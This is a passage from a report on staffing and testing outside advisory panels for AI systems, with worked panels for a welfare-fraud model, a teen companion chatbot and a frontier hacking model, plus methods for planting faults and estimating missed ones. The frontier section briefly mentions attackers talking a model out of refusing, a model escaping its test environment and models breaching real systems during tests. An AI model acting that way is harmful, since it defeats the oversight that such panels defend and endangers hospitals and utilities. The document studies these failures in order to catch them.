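OpenAI did use the council's help elsewhere. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes a planned feature, developed with council members and a network of physicians, that will let adults name a trusted contact. Taking advice to add a protective feature costs a company much less than taking advice to give up a product that might bring in revenue. A company can truthfully list several features its advisers shaped even if it ignored their most important recommendation.

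The public learned of the council's opposition from a newspaper. If OpenAI had owed the council a published answer, it would have had to say whether it disagreed about the harm, thought better age checks would solve the problem, or considered the benefit to adults worth the risk. Each of those claims needs different evidence. Even if engineers halved the error rate, for example, the system would still treat about six million minors as adults each week, and the council could say whether that was acceptable.

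### The duty to answer

An advisory body comes closest to having authority when the decision-maker has to answer its recommendations. The decision-maker should say in writing whether it accepts each one and give the evidence for any refusal. By convention, the British government answers reports by parliamentary select committees within two months. A software release may need a shorter limit of ten working days, but the system shouldn't go live until the reply has arrived and members have had a few days to respond to it.

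METR's review in May is one example of an answer. METR thought the evidence in the February report didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, though it agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so it published its original review, an updated one, and an account of how the two differed. Readers can see the original criticism, from before the company responded.

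A duty to answer won't help if nobody outside sees the answers. It also doesn't force anyone to make the right decision, and none of these cases tests whether it leads to better ones. But a false reason is easier to challenge than no answer. For example, if the city replies that carers' payments affect only a handful of claims, the carer's adviser can check by counting the affected claims.

### Legal protection

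Members who cannot afford a lawyer have more to fear from a confidentiality clause. A professor may have a university's lawyers to call on, but a benefit recipient may stop speaking up after one threatening letter from a vendor, even if the vendor has no case. The appointing authority should therefore promise to pay the legal costs of any member who acts honestly, and the contract should not make members liable for the developer's commercial losses.

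Whistleblowing laws mostly protect employees and other workers, so an unpaid outside member may have little protection. American trade secret law lets a person report a suspected violation of the law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it may not violate any law. The contract should name a regulator or other outside office to which members may report any serious danger, legal or not.

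### Terms to ask for before accepting a seat

The time limits here are judgement calls, and a small body reviewing a simple tool could shorten them.

| Subject | Minimum to ask for | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The running system, tests of the member's own choosing, and all earlier test results | The developer picks every example |
| Time | Papers two weeks ahead, and pay for reading and testing | The launch comes a day after the meeting |
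| Help | An adviser who works for the members and can run tests | Only the developer's engineers can explain the results |
| Confidentiality | A list of secret subjects, with an end date for each | "All information" stays secret for years |
| Publication | The right to say what is missing and whether it matters | The developer can veto the whole report |
| Legal risk | Cover for legal costs, and a named office for urgent warnings | The member must compensate the developer for losses |
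| Changes | A new review if the purpose, setting or users change | The panel approves a general idea once |
| Reply | Written reasons before release | The developer will "consider" the advice |

A candidate who can't get all of these should probably insist on access to the running system, the freedom to describe faults after release, and a written reply. Without access, the member may find nothing, and without the other two, the developer can ignore the member's findings with little consequence. The city should print the terms in the advertisement for the seats, so that a carer gets the same contract as a professor who knows how to negotiate.

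Declining a seat is sometimes the better choice. Because its Fellows had not signed a non-disclosure agreement, the Royal Statistical Society could criticise the grading model freely, and it asked the statistics regulator to investigate. The Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm* reports that the regulator agreed to examine whether the models' developers had followed the official code of practice. The regulator recruited the statisticians David Hand and David Spiegelhalter, among others, for technical oversight, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020), but the students already had their grades by then.

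## Worked examples of three panels and a way to test them

The three nine-member panels below are for a model that flags welfare claims for investigation, a companion chatbot used by teenagers, and a frontier model with strong hacking ability. Every seat allocation is a reasoned proposal, but nobody has tested these panels against others.

### A model that flags welfare claims

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already uses a model of this kind to classify requests for advance benefit payments as high risk of fraud or not, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP acknowledged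 in a later assessment that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

Some failures lie outside the model. Ugale (2026) warns in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners may rely too much on a risk score or look mainly for familiar patterns of fraud. In Rotterdam, a model penalised people who spoke little Dutch or seemed shy to a social worker. Those people could not find out whether the model had flagged them, or why (Global Voices' *Undertones*, 2023).

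| Proposed seat | Main failure to catch | Who nominates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician who tests for bias | The model wrongly flags some groups more often | A statistical society |
| Data engineer | Outdated or mismatched records cause false flags | A university with no part in the project |
| Researcher who studies how staff use software | Investigators trust a high score and stop checking | The same university |
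| Carer with irregular income | Lawful changes in income look like fraud | The ombudsman's committee |
| Person whom the office investigated and cleared | An investigation does harm even when it finds nothing | The ombudsman's committee |
| Claimant who uses a second language | A misunderstanding counts as dishonesty | The ombudsman's committee |
| Welfare rights adviser | The same mistake recurs across many households | Local advice charities, jointly |
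| Fraud investigator from another authority | Flags arrive faster than staff can check them | A professional body |
| Lawyer in public law | People cannot learn or challenge the reason for a flag | A lawyers' association |

Claimants and their adviser hold four of the nine seats because the panel also has to judge how many wrongful investigations are acceptable. The usual ties to the vendor disqualify a member, and so does a job in the department buying the model. Receiving benefits from that department can't disqualify a claimant, but it may make them nervous about criticising the department. The city could offer a nervous claimant a seat on a neighbouring city's panel instead.

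The proposed panel would still be weak on disability unless one of the three claimants is disabled. It would also know little about people who never apply because they fear an investigation. The adviser may have met a few of them, but a survey would better show how common they are.

### A companion chatbot used by teenagers

In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a test of ChatGPT's new mode for teenagers. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the mode launched. After the launch, the chatbot still failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four cases where it should have, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, but these failures would matter at least as much in a product designed for companionship.

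Some faults took weeks to show. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13. The chatbot did keep refusing explicit sexual roleplay. OpenAI objected that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

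Companion apps also collect their users' secrets. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the bankruptcy of Character.AI, in which a bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories. The deal depended on transferring the histories without asking users for permission again.

| Proposed seat | Main failure to catch | Who nominates |
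| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester of long conversations | Safeguards weaken after days or weeks of use | A government testing institute |
| Specialist in age checks and linked accounts | Minors get the adult version, or parents get no alert | A consumer testing body |
| Privacy engineer | Intimate chats leak or pass to a new owner | The data protection authority |
| Two young adults who relied on a companion as teenagers | The chatbot makes it hard to leave or to see friends | Youth organisations, by open call |
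| Parent of a teenager | Parents misunderstand what the controls do | Parents' associations, by open call |
| Adolescent psychiatrist | A reply makes an eating disorder or self-harm worse | A medical college |
| Crisis line worker | The chatbot gives a phone number but keeps the user talking | Crisis charities, jointly |
| Child protection worker | Roleplay resembles grooming | The children's ombudsman |

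Nobody under 18 sits on the panel, because members will have to read conversations about suicide and sex. This leaves a serious gap, since a 20-year-old's memory of being 14 is out of date. A separate group of paid teenagers could try ordinary conversations with the AI system while a youth worker is present, and the two young adults could bring the group's findings to the panel.

Disqualifying ties are hard to judge for this panel. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, although it says it keeps full editorial independence. Its harsh verdict on ChatGPT suggests that the funding hasn't softened its evaluations. Even so, a director's eligibility for the panel should depend on how much of the institute's income comes from the developer under review. A parent who is suing the developer has a stake in a decision against it, and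 should give evidence but not take part in the decision.

Tests will still cover rare failures poorly. If the chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 4,000 conversations has a 4% chance of showing it. At five million conversations a day, it would happen about 50 times daily. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A panel also cannot observe, before release, how three years with a chatbot affect a teenager's friendships.

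### A frontier model with strong hacking ability

To find out whether a model can take over a company's network, it has to be tested on a cyber range, like the ones the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes such a test, on a network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

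The institute ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show how easily a criminal could do the same with the public version. Judging that takes someone who attacks safeguards, which is a different skill from attacking networks. Testing also carries risk. Models from four large developers got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

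The proposed panel therefore has five technical members, compared with three on each of the others.

| Proposed seat | Main failure to catch | Who nominates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack researcher | A poor set-up makes the model look weaker than it is | The national cyber agency |
| Designer of cyber ranges | Results on a simulated network don't carry over to real ones | An engineering academy |
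| Tester of safeguards | Attackers talk the model out of refusing | An engineering academy |
| Specialist in containing AI agents | The model gets out of its test environment | A government testing institute |
| Account and model security engineer | Criminals steal the model or resell access to it | The national cyber agency |
| Hospital network defender | Hospitals can't install fixes before release | A hospital association |
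| Water or power network defender | Even a failed attack stops the plant | The utilities regulator |
| Maintainer of widely used free software | Volunteers can't repair flaws as fast as the model finds them | A software foundation |
| Nurse who has worked through a cyberattack | Managers underestimate what an outage does to patients | A nurses' association |

The utility defender shows why outsiders still matter. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that unexpected traffic can upset industrial systems, so even a failed attack may disrupt an essential service. A panel that counts only successful attacks would miss this. Operators also can't always test or upgrade their equipment without risking an outage, and many are short of staff and money. Four weeks' notice of a new model may not give them enough time to make even one change.

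The same article describes tests by the security company Frenos, in which three of ten models produced complete plans for attacking industrial systems in about 90% of attempts. The models only planned the attacks, so someone who runs a water plant could help by judging which plans would work there.

Adding a sixth AI security specialist would probably help less than adding a first utility defender. Suppose each has a 50% chance of spotting a fault in their own field. If the rest of the panel already catches 80% of faults in the specialist's field but only 10% in the defender's, adding the defender is 4.5 times as valuable when the faults are equally harmful.

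Pay or shares from the developer disqualify a member, as on the other panels, but defenders may also rely on the developer for subsidised access or support. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic's programme pairs its models and engineers with cybersecurity companies. These programmes may do a lot of good, but a hospital that depends on cheap access may hesitate to criticise the provider. At least one of the two network defenders should come from an organisation that receives no such help from the developer. Security companies, by contrast, have an incentive to criticise, because a frightening report is good for their sales.

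The panel would give poor coverage to small organisations with no security staff, such as dental practices, and to countries where none of its members have worked. To review the model's other risks, the organiser would have to call in other people from a roster, such as members of the teenage chatbot panel.

### Planting known faults

An organiser can test a panel by giving it a copy of the system with deliberate faults in it. Medical journals have tested reviewers this way with research papers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment with three papers, each containing nine major errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found about three of the nine errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of the eight added errors.

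A panel of nine should do better than a single reviewer, but its members often miss the same faults, so the organiser has to measure how well they perform as a group.

For each kind of failure on the panel's list, the organiser should plant several faults and keep the answer key sealed. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a study of trainee doctors, similarly put ten errors in each manuscript and recorded them all in a separate file. Members should know that a test is under way, but not which faults are planted.

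For the welfare model, planted faults could include a data field that stands in for nationality and a letter with the wrong appeal deadline. For the companion chatbot, the organiser could switch off the parental alert on some test accounts. For the hacking model, the organiser should plant faults in the test report, which is safer than giving the model new abilities. These faults could include a run that ended too early or a repair schedule that assumes a hospital can restart its scanners at any time.

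The organiser can then compare the final report with the private lists members send in before the meeting, as in these invented results for the welfare panel.

| Kind of fault | Planted | On at least one private list | In the final report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Use by staff | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claimants' daily life | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Law and procedure | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The claimants found every fault in their field, but the panel lost three of the four during discussion. The chair should change how the panel handles their findings, which would help more than adding claimants. On law and procedure, the panel may need another lawyer, or its current lawyer may need more time. Four faults are too few to be sure, because a score of one in four is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The organiser should repeat the exercise before replacing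 anyone.

The copy also needs features that look suspicious but are sound, to identify anyone who objects to everything. DWP similarly gives its staff a mix of high-risk and control cases from the Advances model to limit human bias.

An organiser can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. Engineers will tend to plant engineering faults, so people from several backgrounds, none of them on the panel, should each write some. The organiser can also test the seat allocations by having a second panel with a different line-up review the same copy and seeing which panel finds more faults. At $500 per person per day, nine people cost $9,000 for two days.

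### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults measure the panel, but the city also wants to know how many real faults are left in the system. As in the usability studies, the overlap between reviewers gives an estimate, this time with two halves of the panel that review separately. If the halves find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first half finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second half found 4 of the first half's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the faults, its 10 faults are a third of 30. Together the halves have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

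Biologists developed this method to count animals. They mark the ones they catch and see how many of those turn up in the next catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its use in software inspection to 1992. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete records of what AI agents did.

With few faults in common, the estimate is unstable. Three matches would give a total of 40, and five would give 24. With none, the formula divides by zero. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a correction by Chapman that avoids this,

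(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

which comes to about 28 in the example. The usual 95% range would run from the 18 faults already found to about 41.

A rough estimate can still help the city decide whether to order another review. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and defects, with 30 defects in each document. Chapman's version was the best of six for deciding whether to inspect a document again. Their two thresholds for the share of defects found were 57%, the average for code inspections, and 70%. The panel in the example has found about 65% by Chapman's estimate, so it would pass only the lower threshold. However, an earlier study they cite concluded that none of the models it examined was usable with only two inspectors.

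#### When the estimate is too low

The estimate does not include faults that neither half is able to see. If the system has 15 of these in addition to the 30, the halves will still find 12 and 10 faults with 4 in common, and the estimate will still be 30.

The estimate is also too low when some faults are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy faults, which each half finds with probability 0.9, and 20 hard ones, which each half finds with probability 0.1. Each half finds 20 faults on average, and about 16 of these are found by both. The estimate is then about 24, and the halves together have found nearly 24 different faults. The city would conclude that the review was almost complete even though about 16 faults remained, nearly all of them hard to find.

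#### When the estimate is too high

Now suppose that one half consists of engineers and the other of claimants. The system has 15 technical faults and 15 faults in daily life. Each half finds 60% of its own kind and 10% of the other kind, or 10.5 faults on average. Only 1.8 of these are found by both halves, so the estimate is 10.5 × 10.5 / 1.8, or about 61, twice the true number.

The organiser should therefore put engineers and claimants in both halves. On a nine-member panel, the chair can sit out, and deputies can join where only one member has a particular skill, as with the utility defender. These steps won't remove blind spots that both halves share.

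Clerical mistakes have similar effects. A carer may write "it thinks I'm hiding money" where an engineer writes "income averaged over the wrong period". If the secretary doesn't recognise these as the same fault, the number of matches falls and the estimate rises. False alarms raise it too. If 2 of the second half's 10 findings turn out not to be faults, the estimate should be 24 instead of 30.

These errors can go in opposite directions on real material. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents from a student software course, with naturally occurring defects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

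The organiser can partly check the estimate by planting faults. Suppose the organiser planted 20, and the halves found 12 and 10 of them, with 8 in common. The formula would give 15, a quarter too low. If real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, the city should raise its estimate of real faults from 30 to 40. It should also look at how serious the 18 known faults are, because the estimate covers only the number of faults, and a single remaining one might expose every claimant's bank details.

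### Comparing the findings with what happens after release

Six months or a year after release, the organiser can compare the incidents with the private lists, the final report and the developer's reply.

| What the records show | What probably needs to change |
| --- | --- |
| No member had raised the problem | Membership, access or testing time |
| A member raised it, but the report left it out | The way the panel discusses findings |
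| The report included it, but the developer did nothing | The panel's authority, or the developer's reasons |
| The developer changed the system, but the problem remained | Testing after repairs |

Known incidents are an incomplete sample, because someone whom a welfare model wrongly flags may never learn that a model was involved. Officials don't always provide the missing numbers, either. In October 2026 a British MP asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for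 review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review isn't a fraud investigation. A panel should therefore agree before release which events the department will count, and in which groups.

Hacking incidents are hard to connect with a particular model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, largely because attack software is widely available alongside cheap open models and illegally resold access. A hospital may suffer such an attack soon after the release of a model that had nothing to do with it. How accurate a panel's prediction looks also depends on when it is checked. On 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record pace of software repairs, so a prediction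 of more attacks would have looked alarmist then, though sensible two months later.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because a fault that the developer fixes causes no incidents. To check the warning, the developer can run the old version on stored cases without acting on the results. If the old version wrongly flags 300 carers, the carer on the panel should get credit for preventing those errors.

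### Counting whose concerns changed the system

The secretary can keep a tracker like the West Midlands committee's, expanded to show who first raised each concern, what the developer had already planned, and whether any change worked. Public Law Project, a legal charity, describes a case that could be recorded this way in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The charity gave a parliamentary committee evidence about bias in DWP's automated systems. The committee cited it in concluding that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias. The charity can reasonably claim some credit for the promise, although the account is its own. The secretary shouldn't record the promise as a change to the model, because it concerned only publication.

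Suppose that after a year, 15 of the 20 concerns raised by technical members of the welfare panel have changed the system, compared with 2 of the 8 raised by claimants. The department may be ignoring claimants, or the engineers may have reported many small errors that took an hour to fix while the claimants asked for changes to the whole appeal process. The secretary should compare concerns of similar severity and cost, and count objections to having the system separately from faults in it.

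The rejected concerns are worth following for at least another year. If three of the claimants' six rejected warnings later match real incidents, the department had the knowledge it needed and failed to use it. If none do, the department may have been right to reject them, provided it looked for incidents. A warning as vague as "people may suffer" makes this comparison useless because it fits almost any incident. Members should write predictions that could turn out wrong, such as "the model will flag carers at least twice as often as other claimants with the same income".
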